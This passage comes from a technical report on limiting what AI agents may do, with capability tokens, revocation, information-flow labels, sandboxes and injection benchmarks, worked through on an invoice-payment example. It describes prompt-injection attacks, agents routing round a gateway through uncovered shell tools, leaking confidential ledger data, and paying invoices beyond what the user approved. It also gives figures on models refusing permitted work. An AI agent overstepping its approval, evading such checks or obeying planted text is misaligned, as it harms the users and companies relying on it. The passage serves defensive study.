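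Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give a similar example. An agent may spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only computer in the cloud. The payment, the amount and the receipt are all correct, but the provider delivers a machine with an administrator's credential and access to the outside network. A check of the purchase finds nothing wrong. Their system therefore makes a separate decision about what came back, in six steps:

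1. Propose. The agent asks to open the portal account.
2. Reserve. The system sets aside the money or other resources that the request will use.
3. Dispatch. The system sends the request.
4. Quarantine. The returned key goes into a vault that the agent can't read.
5. Resolve. Software written for this provider works out from authenticated records what the key can actually do.
6. Activate. The system compares those powers with the limits of the task, taking into account everything the task already has.

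If the key passes the check, the agent gets a reference to it rather than the key itself, and a broker checks again at each later use. A key that can place orders stays in the vault. If the records don't show whether a key can place orders, the system either treats it as having the broadest permissions it could have or refuses to activate it.

The amount an agent spends is a poor measure of such access, because even a free account can add powers. A refund doesn't remove any powers, so the agent may get its 20 dollars back and still have a working credential until someone cancels it.

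In tests on 60 prepared sequences of events, the rules accepted all 20 harmless ones and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a Docker container test, both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized start request. Zhu and Wang chose the cases themselves, so the results show that the rules work as designed but don't show whether they cover what real providers return. The safety proofs also assume that every new credential passes through the broker. If Halden's portal emails a password to an inbox the agent can read, the agent can read the password before any quarantine.

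### Two subagents under one ceiling

Attenuation rules limit each token to the authority of its parent, but they don't limit the combined authority of sibling tokens. Suppose the main agent may pay listed suppliers up to 3,000 euros in total and gives two subagents tokens for up to 2,000 euros each. Both tokens are narrower than the parent, and both chains are valid, yet together the subagents can spend 4,000 euros.

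In the holiday example in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, subagents could together exceed the coordinating agent's budget even if each grant is below it. A user gives the coordinating agent 5,000 dollars, and it passes 1,500 to a subagent that reserves flights. Three other subagents handle hotels, restaurants and local transport. If each of them also got 1,500 dollars, the four grants would total 6,000. *AgentCap*'s condition *b′* ≤ *b* has the same gap. A parent with five calls could give five to each of three workers, allowing fifteen in total unless the gateway also counts them against the parent's limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a version of this case as an exercise, in which two agents each stay within their own limit but together exceed the company's.

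One solution is to divide the budget in advance, so that the subagents' limits add up to no more than the main agent's. With a budget of 3,000 euros, if one subagent gets 2,000, the other gets at most 1,000. The issuer has to make and record this division, because the main agent could sign a third token offline and no gate would check all three together. The drawback is that one subagent can run out of money while the other has some left unused.

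The alternative is a shared count. When a subagent wants to pay *x* euros, the gate looks at every token *T* in the chain, with its limit *B* and the amount *s* already spent under it, and requires

*s*(*T*) + *x* ≤ *B*(*T*) for every *T*.

If the first subagent has spent 1,800 euros and the second requests 1,500, the second is within its own limit. But the total under the main agent's token would be 3,300, so the gate rejects the request. The gate has to update all the counts in one atomic step, as it does for single-use tokens. It also needs one record per invoice, or both subagents could pay invoice 4472 without reaching any limit.

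A shared count fails if the main agent can get a second root token with a fresh budget. Zhu and Wang prevent this by applying one joint limit to all grants that have the same issuer, controlling party and policy version. In their example, the limit is one active subagent, and a second grant doesn't allow another, even if the new subagent is free and registers under a different name.

### Revoking a chain

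If the user withdraws approval for the five invoices at 2:05 p.m., the payment program's token is still unexpired and validly signed. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the maximum authority a delegation grants from the authority an agent can use at the moment, and attenuation sets only the maximum. To stop the payment, the gate has to check whether anyone has withdrawn a token further up the delegation chain.

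*AgentCap* checks for revocation at every step for each call and never relies on an earlier result, so withdrawing the main agent's token also stops the subagent and the payment program. In the holiday example, the user can stop all the agents by revoking the coordinator's grant, because a booking service that follows the chain will find the revocation.

Withdrawals take effect more slowly in the two offline drafts. Niyikiza's draft does not cover revoking individual tokens and relies on short lifetimes, so the payment could go out until 2:10. In SPT-Txn, a token can refer to an entry in a signed list of revoked tokens. The gate reads a saved copy of this list, so a withdrawal takes effect when the next copy arrives. If the copy is missing or out of date, the gate refuses the call.

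When agents create tokens offline, the issuer may not know that a token exists, so it can't add the token's identifier to a revocation list. The company then has to revoke the nearest ancestor token it knows about, which may also stop subagents that have done nothing wrong. But if the company revokes only the subagent's token, the main agent can immediately sign another one. After a subagent has misbehaved, the company should also revoke the main agent's token and issue a new one without the right to delegate, or without the two Halden invoices.

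## What a valid token still allows, and what to add

Suppose the payment tool sends the money and then copies the bank details printed on the invoice into Halden's supplier record. The user approves 840 euros for invoice 4471, to the account on file. The call matches the token, so the gate runs the tool, and Halden gets its money. But if someone has forged the invoice with their own account number, that number is now in the supplier record. The next payment, 790 euros for invoice 4472, goes to the forger. The user approves it because the prompt describes the destination as "Halden's account on file".

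Both tokens were valid. A fingerprint of the supplier record wouldn't have helped, since the record changed before the second approval.

### Matching calls with effects nobody expected

An agent's action can go beyond its approval in two ways. First, the call may differ from what the user approved, for example by naming invoice 4472 or coming from another agent. A gate can detect this by comparing the call with the token. Second, the call may match the token exactly but do more than the user expected, as with the payment above.

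Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, states the distinction formally. In simplified notation, let *c* be the call, *s* the state of the system when the call runs, *E*(*c*, *s*) everything that happens as a result, and *P* the effects that the approval covers. The action goes too far if

*c* does not match the approval, or *E*(*c*, *s*) ⊄ *P*.

A gate that compares fields can check only the first condition, because the second depends on the state *s*, which isn't part of the call. Two companies can send identical payment calls even if only one of them has a tool that rewrites supplier records.

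Wang built a prototype, Approval Token, to see how much a token can prevent. It is a keyed hash over seven fields: the person who approved, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the scope and the expiry time. If the approval covers a pattern of commands, the arguments field holds a hash of the pattern, since nobody knows the exact command yet. Wang used 118 recorded runs of Claude Code to work out which calls the prototype would have blocked.

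| What went wrong | Without the token | With the token |
|---|---|---|
| An agent other than the approved one made the call | 18 of 19 runs | 0 |
| The call came from a different session | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| A command within an approved pattern had wider effects (scope class) | 20 of 20 | 20 |
| An approved exact command had wider effects (argument class) | 9 of 20 | 8 |
| The description for the user left out what the command touched | 2 of 20 | 2 |
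| The agent used a different tool from the approved one | 0 of 19 | 0 |

The token removed agent and session mismatches but did almost nothing to limit wider effects. In the only argument-class run whose result changed, the agent had added a second command to the approved one. The harness accepted the longer text, but the token's exact comparison rejected it.

The study is a single-author working draft from September 2026 and covers one harness with one model. Claude Code's saved rules don't record a session, so the session result comes from an invented earlier session that Wang wrote into the token, not from a real approval and its later reuse. Six live runs, three each for the agent and session classes, confirmed the blocking, but none finished its task afterwards. It therefore remains untested whether the token can block a wrongful handover and still let a legitimate one through. The prototype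 also kept its signing key in a file that the agent's user account could read.

Wang points out that asking again whenever the system has changed since the approval would have caught none of the measured cases, because the cause was already there when the approval was given. To catch wider effects, somebody has to find out beforehand what the call will do, which Wang did not attempt. A developer could run the payment tool once against a copy of the company's records and list the differences. The list would show one transfer and one change to Halden's bank details. The company could then stop the tool from changing the bank details, or at least show that change in the prompt.

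### What the agent still knows

A token limits an agent's actions, but it doesn't control how the agent later uses what it has read. To pay invoice 4471, an agent reads the ledger under a valid token. The token then expires, but the ledger stays in the agent's context. An hour later, Halden asks when its money will arrive, and the user approves a reply under a second token, which allows one email to Halden's address. The agent writes that the payment went out on Tuesday and, to be helpful, adds that two other suppliers are still waiting for 6,200 euros. The gate allows the email because the tool, recipient and number of emails all match the second token.

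Adding a hash of the text to the token ensures that the agent sends what the user saw. The user still has to notice the extra sentence, and is likely to in a three-line email but unlikely to in a long attachment. Software could search the text for figures from the ledger, but it would miss a sentence like "we are behind with most suppliers this month".

Reading the ledger is safe if nothing leaves the company, and writing to suppliers is safe if the agent knows nothing confidential, but an agent that can do both could leak the ledger. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a similar agent that sorts bug reports and can publish a file of passwords because it can both read private files and post public comments. A rule against such combinations, like *AgentCap*'s, helps only if it also takes into account what the agent has already read.

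Information can also pass between sessions. In Wang's live runs, a setting on the test machine gave every new session a summary of an earlier one, and in five of the six runs that summary described the previous test. The summaries did not affect the gate's decisions, which depended only on the fields of the call, but they could have influenced which calls the model tried.

### A fresh context for each action

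The simplest remedy is to write the email in a context that never contained the ledger. The harness starts a second agent with Halden's question and the invoice number, amount and date of payment. That agent can't reveal what other suppliers are owed because those figures aren't in its context. It must also lack permission to read the ledger, or it could look them up.

Trimming the existing context is less reliable. If the harness deletes only the ledger, the agent's later messages may still repeat parts of it, and a summary may too. The harness would have to delete everything the model wrote after reading the ledger.

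A fresh context creates its own problems. An agent that starts with one after the time-out has no information about the first payment attempt, so payments have to be recorded outside the model. Someone also has to decide which facts to pass on. If the first agent writes the handover in its own words, the ledger can leak through it, so the harness should fill in a fixed form from the company's records.

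*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of how well separate contexts limit exposure to sensitive information. The simulation used no language model. Some tool calls brought in sensitive information, and any agent that received it counted as exposed from then on. With more agents, a smaller share of the tool calls involved sensitive information or an exposed agent. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the share further.

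The drawback was more channels to monitor. If all agents can contact each other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. Routing all messages through a central agent needs fewer connections, but that agent passes sensitive information along. In a task of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, this arrangement did about five percentage points worse than direct connections. No arrangement prevented the spread entirely. For the invoices, this suggests having one agent read the ledger and another write to suppliers, without passing any ledger text through the main agent.

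### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control is a more systematic remedy. It attaches labels to data, copies them to whatever a program derives from the data, and checks them before each tool call. One label lists who may read the data, and another records whether it comes from a trusted source. If the agent combines *x* and *y* into *z*, then

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

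and *z* counts as trusted only if both *x* and *y* do. An email may go out only if every recipient is among the readers of its contents. Say the user and the bookkeeper may read the ledger, and Halden may also read invoice 4471. A text based on both then has only the user and the bookkeeper as readers, so the gate blocks the email to Halden. Paraphrasing doesn't get around this, because the label depends on where the information came from, not on the wording.

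Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a model used to write a sentence. It is safe to assume that the model used everything, but this also blocks harmless sentences, such as one saying that the payment went out on Tuesday. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns of label explosion, where every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless.

**FIDES.** Microsoft's system reduces this problem by hiding untrusted data from the model. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Halden's email would pass through it like this:

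1. The mail tool returns the email. FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, whether the email is about a payment. The second model may answer only yes or no.
3. The main model reads the answer. A rule can accept this one bit as harmless, because it has no room for instructions.
4. The main model looks up the payment and prepares a reply.

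If the main model opens the full email instead, its context counts as untrusted from then on, and FIDES blocks consequential calls such as payments. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that restricting answers to yes or no, or to a choice from a short list, excludes account numbers and amounts, the values a payment most needs. This isn't a problem for Halden, because the account number should come from the supplier record anyway. For a new supplier, the user would have to confirm the number.

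In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 planted attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched on. Without any attack, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and FIDES completed 52.5%. Many of those tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) improved on this in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* by telling the model about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. Their agent completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than FIDES and cut human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, so if an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of giving ten approvals.

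An endorsement is a broad approval, though. If the user endorses Halden's email so that the agent can answer the query, the new bank details in it become trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately offer no such shortcut for releasing confidential data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation.

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. By default, FIDES treats a tool without a label as trusted and public, so if someone forgets to label the ledger tool, the agent can send the ledger's data anywhere. Labels also last for the whole run by default, unless someone removes the labeled content from the context, so they work better combined with fresh contexts.

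CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a privileged model receives the user's request and writes the plan as a program in restricted Python. A quarantined model without tools extracts values from emails and documents. An interpreter runs the program, records each value's source and permitted readers, and applies rules to each tool call. Halden's email can change a value but can't add a step, so no email can cause a change of bank details unless the plan includes one. Because the plan can't depend on what the agent finds along the way, CaMeL is a poor fit for a request such as "deal with Halden's email".

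Recent results confirm that CaMeL protects agents, but it also lowers task completion and adds processing. In tests on five models in *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, fewer than 3% of attacks on CaMeL succeeded. Without attacks, agents completed from about a quarter to somewhat over half of the tasks, depending on the model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had described CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of unprotected agents, which now looks too favorable. The added processing varies widely between systems. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured how much more text the models processed than with an unprotected agent. The overhead was 1.88 times for a system based on CaMeL and 29.6 times for one based on FIDES, which sends the full history to the planning model again at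 every step.

CaMeL applies its rules to each tool call separately, which makes them awkward for stopping dangerous combinations of calls. Nikolaou and colleagues add a program that checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It could enforce a rule such as "no email to an outside address after reading the ledger". If some path through the plan breaks the rule, the program returns that path to the model, which repairs the plan.

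Labels can help with handovers too. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a subagent keeps its tools, but the labels restrict its calls once it has read untrusted data. A subagent handling the remaining invoices could be free to look up orders but lose the power to pay as soon as it opened a supplier's PDF.

Labels can't distinguish invoice 4471 from invoice 4472, since both numbers come from the company's own ledger. FIDES also leaves a small leak, because it tracks data that moves directly from one place to another but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's behavior. If the agent visits Halden's web portal only when the ledger shows a discrepancy, Halden can infer the discrepancy from the visit.

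When a label blocks an email that the user wants to send, *APPA* (2026) lets the user make an exception for that call only, for the same reason that a payment token works once. The next email still needs its own decision.

### Sandboxes, narrower tools and a classifier

A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can reach only the files and network addresses on a set list. It is the most direct defence against a payment tool that also secretly updates supplier records. The company runs the tool where it can contact the bank and read supplier records but not change them. The transfer then goes through and the update fails, whatever the call contained. The builder has to test this carefully, because the tool might crash after paying but before storing the receipt.

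A sandbox doesn't control individual actions. If it allows the bank connection for paying 4471, it allows the same connection for paying 4472, and it can't undo a transfer. Wang tried OpenAI's Codex CLI without a person at the keyboard and found no check on individual calls within the chosen sandbox level, so choosing a level resembles giving a session-wide approval. Wang could not confirm from the documentation whether the lack of a check was intended.

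Narrower tools remove choices before the model can make them. The company can split the payment tool in two, so that changing a supplier record needs its own call and its own token. It can also have the tool accept only an invoice number and take the amount and account from the ledger. For emails, the agent could choose among eight standard replies. Such a choice carries at most

log₂ 8 = 3 bits

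of information, whereas a free text can contain the whole ledger. The disadvantage is that someone has to build and maintain the tools, and an unusual query won't fit any of the eight replies. Even a rough selection of tools helps, however. Costa and colleagues also tested a defense in which a model removes the tools a task doesn't need before work begins. It reduced the successful attacks from 152 to 20. It can't stop an agent from paying the wrong invoice, because a payment task needs the payment tool.

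A classifier like the one in auto mode can assess meaning, which exact rules can't. It could detect that a reply to Halden mentions other suppliers' debts. Classifiers often miss ordinary operations on the wrong target, so they should be able to block a call or require the user's approval, but never to allow something the gate has refused. Reviews take time and money, and false alarms add more prompts for the user.

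The table shows what each addition would do if a token were broad enough to let the action through.

| Adjacent action | Fresh context | Labels | Sandbox | Narrower tools | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay invoice 4472 | Less likely, because the old "yes" is gone | No | No | No, the same tool pays both | Sometimes |
| Change Halden's bank details | Only if the email is left out | Yes, the number comes from an untrusted email | Yes, if supplier records are read-only | Yes, if the agent has no tool for it | Sometimes |
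| Repeat the payment after the time-out | No, and it can make a repeat more likely | No | No | Yes, if the tool allows one payment per invoice | Sometimes |
| Hand the other invoices to a subagent | No | Partly, the subagent can't pay after reading untrusted text | It can't pay if it has no route to the bank | It can't pay if it gets only lookup tools | Sometimes |
| Email Halden the ledger | Yes, if the new agent can't read the ledger | Yes, Halden isn't a permitted reader | Only by blocking outside email altogether | Yes, with standard replies | Sometimes |

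Of these additions, only the classifier directly addresses invoice 4472, so the token's own limits matter most in that case. For a small company, the best first steps are probably splitting the payment tool and writing emails in a fresh context, since neither requires labeling all its data. Labels become worthwhile when the agent reads a lot of text from outsiders and has powerful tools.

### How much the model's judgment still matters

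Microsoft writes that FIDES "sidesteps the model entirely." The model chooses an action, and the framework determines whether it is allowed. If the framework is strict enough, the model's judgment might seem not to matter.

The claim is strong against outside attackers, since successful attacks fell from 152 to none. But it assumes that the labels and rules are right and that the gate covers every tool. In one of Wang's live runs, the gate refused a command that would have read a file, but the agent could still have opened the file with a tool the gate did not cover. The file stayed closed only because the model chose not to use that tool.

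Even with complete coverage, the agent still makes choices within its scope. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if there is a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's description, which an outsider could have written, and gave the model only the trusted details, such as the amount and date. Costa and colleagues report that the model found a large payment suspicious and, as the rules allowed, changed the password without ever looking at the description.

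The bounded approval for the forty invoices leaves far more room. All forty together fit under its 20,000-euro ceiling, so the gate would accept any selection of them, and there are

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

selections. One pays for everything the company has received and holds back the doubtful invoices, while another pays only the doubtful ones. The gate also can't make the agent pay Halden on time, because it can only block actions. The plan checker in *CaMeLoT* can require that every path through a plan includes a certain step, such as comparing an invoice with its order. It can't ensure that the agent makes the comparison well.

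Narrowing the scope to one exact payment removes nearly all of these choices, but a user who must approve forty exact payments does most of the work the agent was supposed to save. So the agent's judgment matters within any scope broad enough to be useful.

However badly the model chooses, enforcement stops it from spending more than 20,000 euros under this approval or paying an unlisted account, as long as no tool can quietly change the list. A builder can therefore set the limits so that the company could afford the loss from the worst choice they allow. The builder still has to test how often the model chooses well within those limits.

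## Testing the limits and measuring what they cost

A gate is ordinary code that returns the same result for the same call every time, so a tester can check it one case at a time. The model's choices vary from run to run, so judging them takes many runs and some statistics. Testing the gate first makes sense because its failures are easy to find and fix.

### One approved payment, changed one part at a time

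The tester starts with the call the user approved, a payment of 840 euros for invoice 4471 to Halden's account on file, made by the invoice agent in its current session before the token expires. The tester first confirms that this call goes through, since a gate that refuses everything would pass all the other tests. The tester then changes one part of the call at a time and leaves the rest as it was.

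| What changes | Call that the tester sends | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 840 euros for 4471, to the account on file | One transfer |
| Nothing, but the first reply gets lost | The same call with the same idempotency key | The saved result, and still only one transfer |
| Amount | 8,400 euros | Refusal |
| Payee | The account number from the email | Refusal |
| Invoice | 4472, also for 840 euros | Refusal |
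| Tool | Change Halden's bank details | Refusal |
| Agent | The subagent presents a copy of the token | Refusal |
| Session | The agent presents the token in a new session | Refusal |
| Time | The same call one second after expiry | Refusal |
| Repetition | A second payment of 4471 with a new key | Refusal |
| Ledger | The same call after a credit note has lowered the invoice to 640 euros | Refusal, and a new prompt for 640 euros |

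Each row needs a fresh token and a restored copy of the test bank, except the retry and the repetition, which have to follow a first payment. If the other rows shared a token, the first payment would use it up, and the gate would refuse every later call for that reason alone. The repetition test should also include a request to the issuer, which must not issue a second token for the same approval.

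The tester should also check why the gate refused. If the session check stopped the subagent's call, the agent check is still untested. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that returns a reason code with every refusal, such as one naming the caller's role or the forbidden file path, which makes such mix-ups easy to spot. To find out whether money moved, the tester should read the test bank's list of transfers, not the gate's reply.

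Sending each changed call once with the standing login and no gate helps show whether the test bank would accept it. If the bank rejects the call anyway, perhaps because the account number is invalid, a refusal at the gate isn't evidence that the token's limits work.

Another test checks whether the agent can get around the gate. Kodathala connected two agent programs to the gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway. In the invoice example, the tester could switch off the payment tool, ask the agent to pay invoice 4471 anyway, and check whether a transfer appears.

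Once written, these tests take a few minutes to run, so a builder can repeat them after every change to the policy, the tools or the harness. The exception is the test for the race between two gates, which a tester has to run hundreds of times because the race depends on timing.

### What 20 clean runs prove

Suppose the builder now watches the agent work through the queue 20 times, and it never tries to pay invoice 4472 without asking. The true failure rate could still be far from zero. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a proportion from a small sample, gives the range of rates that fit the result. With no failures in *n* runs, its upper end is

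*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

For 20 clean runs, the upper end is 3.84 / 23.84, or about 16%. At that rate, the agent would try to pay about six of the forty invoices without approval. An agent that fails one run in twenty has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting through 20 runs without a failure. The upper end falls to 3.7% after 100 clean runs and to 1% after about 380.

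Kodathala's own benchmark test was too small to show which arrangement is safest. It used AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 combinations of user task and planted instruction for each arrangement. With the gateway, no attack succeeded on either of two recent models, but none succeeded without any defense either. With spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions, two of the 20 attacks succeeded on one model. The interval for two successes in 20 is 3% to 30%, which overlaps with the interval for none in 20. Kodathala also calls the spotlighting result a small-sample signal.

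In the same test, the agent completed 100% of ordinary tasks without the gateway and 80% with it. One blocked payment, the first to a new payee, caused the whole drop. This implies that there were only five tasks, so the 80% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 96%.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Twenty repeats of one scenario show how the agent handles that scenario, but they are weak evidence of how it will handle the next supplier's invoice. For a fixed number of runs, using more scenarios with fewer repeats of each is usually better.

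### Refusals of legitimate work

A test that counts only wrong actions would give a perfect score to an agent that does nothing, so Surapani and colleagues want evaluations to also count the legitimate tasks that a defense wrongly denies because they resemble attacks.

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this problem can be. It uses four versions of each task, all with the same tools and similar steps: ordinary permitted work, permitted work that looks risky, forbidden work that looks routine, and openly harmful work. If an agent completes the ordinary version but not the risky-looking one, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

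GPT-5.5 acted safely in 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. A version of Qwen3.8-27B with its safety training removed acted safely in 66.4% of the forbidden tasks and completed 90.2% of the permitted ones. The trade-off can be less steep, since Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5's 99.5% on the forbidden tasks and completed 58.7% of the permitted ones, about twice as many as GPT-5.5.

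These are refusals by models, whereas a gate follows exact rules instead of impressions of risk. But a gate can also block legitimate work, for example when a policy author forgets that suppliers sometimes change banks. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark for checks placed just before an agent acts, devotes 56 of its 106 scenarios to work that should go ahead and reports how often the check wrongly holds it up.

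A test set for the Halden gate should have a similar balance. Legitimate calls that a gate might refuse include:

- the first payment to a new supplier whom the user has just approved;
- a payment with the account number written in groups of four digits;
- a payment in the last few seconds before the token expires;
- a payment to Halden after a genuine change of bank details that two people have confirmed;
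- the retry after the lost reply.

### AgentCap and Progent on the same attacks

*AgentCap* reports benchmark results for both ordinary and attacked tasks. It uses all of AgentDojo, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones, and the 1,054 attacks of InjecAgent, an older benchmark in which planted text is meant to make an agent do damage or leak data. InjecAgent has no ordinary tasks, so the researchers built 51 from its 17 user requests. Each model ran the same tasks with and without AgentCap.

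| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with | Change in clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0% | 75.68%, 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 62.24% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0% | 72.96%, 65.37% | −5.9 points |

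The fall in successful attacks is far too large to be due to chance. Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o only required the agent to write a certain text, which a gate in front of the tools can't prevent. Others used a tool argument that the policy didn't protect, or a value from a field that nobody had labeled as untrusted.

The losses on clean tasks are less certain. On AgentDojo, a loss of 3.1 points is three tasks out of 97, and 7.2 points is seven. Each arrangement ran only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) ran a similar system on AgentDojo three times per setting, and the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.1 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the type of task. A loss of three points in one run may therefore be partly noise.

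The policies are a bigger concern because the researchers knew which tasks would come. They wrote the policies from the descriptions of the tools and of the benchmark's own user tasks, then froze them before the runs. The policies contain no rules aimed at particular attack texts, so the security result is fair. But a company writing a policy doesn't know what its staff will ask for months later, so its policy would probably block more legitimate work than these did.

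OpenAI has also replaced both models since then, and GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning effort set to none. Newer models resist simple planted instructions better, as in Kodathala's test, so a gate has fewer attacks to stop.

*AgentCap* also compares its system with Progent, in which a model writes the policy for each task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, agents under Progent completed 68.04% of clean tasks and 59.64% under attack, compared with 78.35% and 74.88% under AgentCap. Progent also let more attacks through. According to *AgentCap*, the generated policies often allowed only the values the model had anticipated from the task, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values.

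Another team might have reached a different ranking. Shi and colleagues had measured 1.0% for Progent, also with GPT-4o, which is lower than AgentCap's 5.09%. The AgentCap tests included two attacks that Progent's released software disables, and other settings may also have differed.

Muruaga compared Progent with another rival system, using handwritten policies for both. Neither let any attack through. Under attack, agents with Progent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks, while agents with Muruaga's system completed 58.8% and 86.7%. Progent's weak result in the AgentCap comparison therefore probably comes from the generated policies, not from how it enforces them. Who writes the policy may matter more to a builder than which system they choose.

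### A compromised agent and a harmful payment

An attack success rate combines two events. The model chooses a wrong action, and the system carries it out. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, a study from October, measures them separately. Let *q* be the model's request and *I* the set of requests that the task allows. The model is compromised if

*q* ∉ *I*,

and the result is a harmful execution if, in addition, the service carries out *q*. A gate can prevent only the harmful execution.

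The usual way to compare two gates is to run the agent afresh with each. The model may then ask to delete a file in the first run and to read it in the second, and the second gate looks better by luck. Hagverdiyev avoids this with paired replay:

1. The model reads the user's task and requests the data it needs.
2. It receives the data, which contains a planted instruction, and produces its next request.
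3. The software saves this request, including its arguments.
4. It restores the test environment and sends the saved request with the first kind of credential. It then does the same with each of the others.
5. If the service refuses, the model sees the refusal and chooses one more step.

Wang's replay of recorded Claude Code runs followed a similar idea, with a token added afterwards. Hagverdiyev compared four conditions:

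- a broad bearer token, with a valid signature and expiry but no limits on actions or resources;
- a scoped token, which lists the permitted actions and resources;
- a scoped token with DPoP, which ties it to the holder's key;
- a scoped token that Open Policy Agent, a separate program for policy decisions, checks.

The study used 128 handwritten scenarios about files, calendars, mail and payments. Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, went through each scenario ten times. After reading the planted text, they made 2,054 requests outside the task. With the broad token, the service carried out 1,649 of these, and the other 405 failed for unrelated reasons, such as a calendar that didn't exist. With each of the three scoped arrangements, the service carried out none of them, and it refused none of the 2,463 tool requests that the tasks permitted.

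Hagverdiyev points out that a correctly working list of permitted actions should produce zero. The more useful finding is that 2,054 requests were compromised in every condition, because they were the same requests. A company that looked only at the zero could conclude that its agent had become trustworthy. DPoP and the separate policy program made no difference because none of these attacks involved a stolen token or a tampered service.

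The models varied in what they did after a refusal. Qwen3 4B chose a safe next step every time, while Mistral 7B did so in only 54% of cases with the scoped token. A safe step could mean doing nothing, so these figures don't measure how many tasks the agents finished.

In this study, the researcher supplied the list of permitted actions for each task, so the experiment tests enforcement but not the harder work of turning a user's words into limits. The list also doesn't limit how many times an agent can repeat an action. In an earlier pilot, the scoped token allowed an agent to pay a legitimate bill twice. With two larger commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3, none of 487 valid decisions under attack fell outside the task. This reflects well on the models but doesn't test whether the gate blocks wrong calls. The one-change tests do check this, because the tester sends the wrong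 calls directly.

A builder can keep the same two counts in daily use: how many calls the agent proposed outside its approval, and how many of those went through. If the first count doubles after a change of model while the second stays at zero, no money has been lost, but any gap in the gate has become more dangerous.

### Why an injection benchmark misses invoice 4472

AgentDojo and InjecAgent count a failure when the agent does what an attacker wanted. If an agent pays invoice 4472 because it took approval for invoice 4471 to cover both, no attacker is involved, so the attack success rate doesn't change. Qu and colleagues, whose benchmark covers overeager coding agents, also treat injection as a separate question.

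Completion rates and damage counts can also miss the payment. In AuthorizationBench, Zhang and colleagues found an unauthorized action in 1,209 of the 6,327 runs in which the agent completed its task, or 19.1%, so a high completion rate is weak evidence that an agent stayed within scope. Counting damage can miss overstepping too, because 36.6% of it occurred in tasks where it caused no direct harm to safety or privacy.

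A model can also resist attacks better than it stays within its limits. In the matched pairs of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 18.4% of runs under ordinary pressure and in 11.7% under a planted instruction. The other three models also overstepped more often under ordinary pressure.

Defenses against injection also miss this case. AgentCap's provenance check lets invoice 4472 through because Halden's account is in a trusted record. Kodathala's gateway lets it through too, because it verifies which user is behind each call and the user here is the right one.

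One of Muruaga's experiments inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, instead of waiting for planted text to fool the model. The system then compares the call with the declared task and with what the session has already done. It blocked every attempt to send data or money out, but 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. In 14 of these, the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's task, such as editing a scheduled payment when the task also called for an edit. The same difficulty arises without an attacker when an agent pays invoice 4471 and then goes on to pay 4472.

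To measure context reuse directly, a builder can prepare three versions of one conversation:

1. The user approves invoice 4471, the agent pays it, and 4472 comes next in the queue.
2. The bookkeeper has already paid 4471, so the context contains no approval, and 4472 comes next.
3. The user has asked the agent to pay every Halden invoice under 1,000 euros that matches an order, and 4472 qualifies.

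To measure the effect of the old "yes", the builder compares how often the agent tries to pay 4472 in the first two versions. The third version shows whether the agent still acts when it should. If the true rates in the first two versions were 20% and 10%, the builder would need about 200 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The test has to let the agent act. Asking it what it would do is easier but misleading. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that models ask the user less often when acting than their own judgments suggest.

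### What a 200-call task costs

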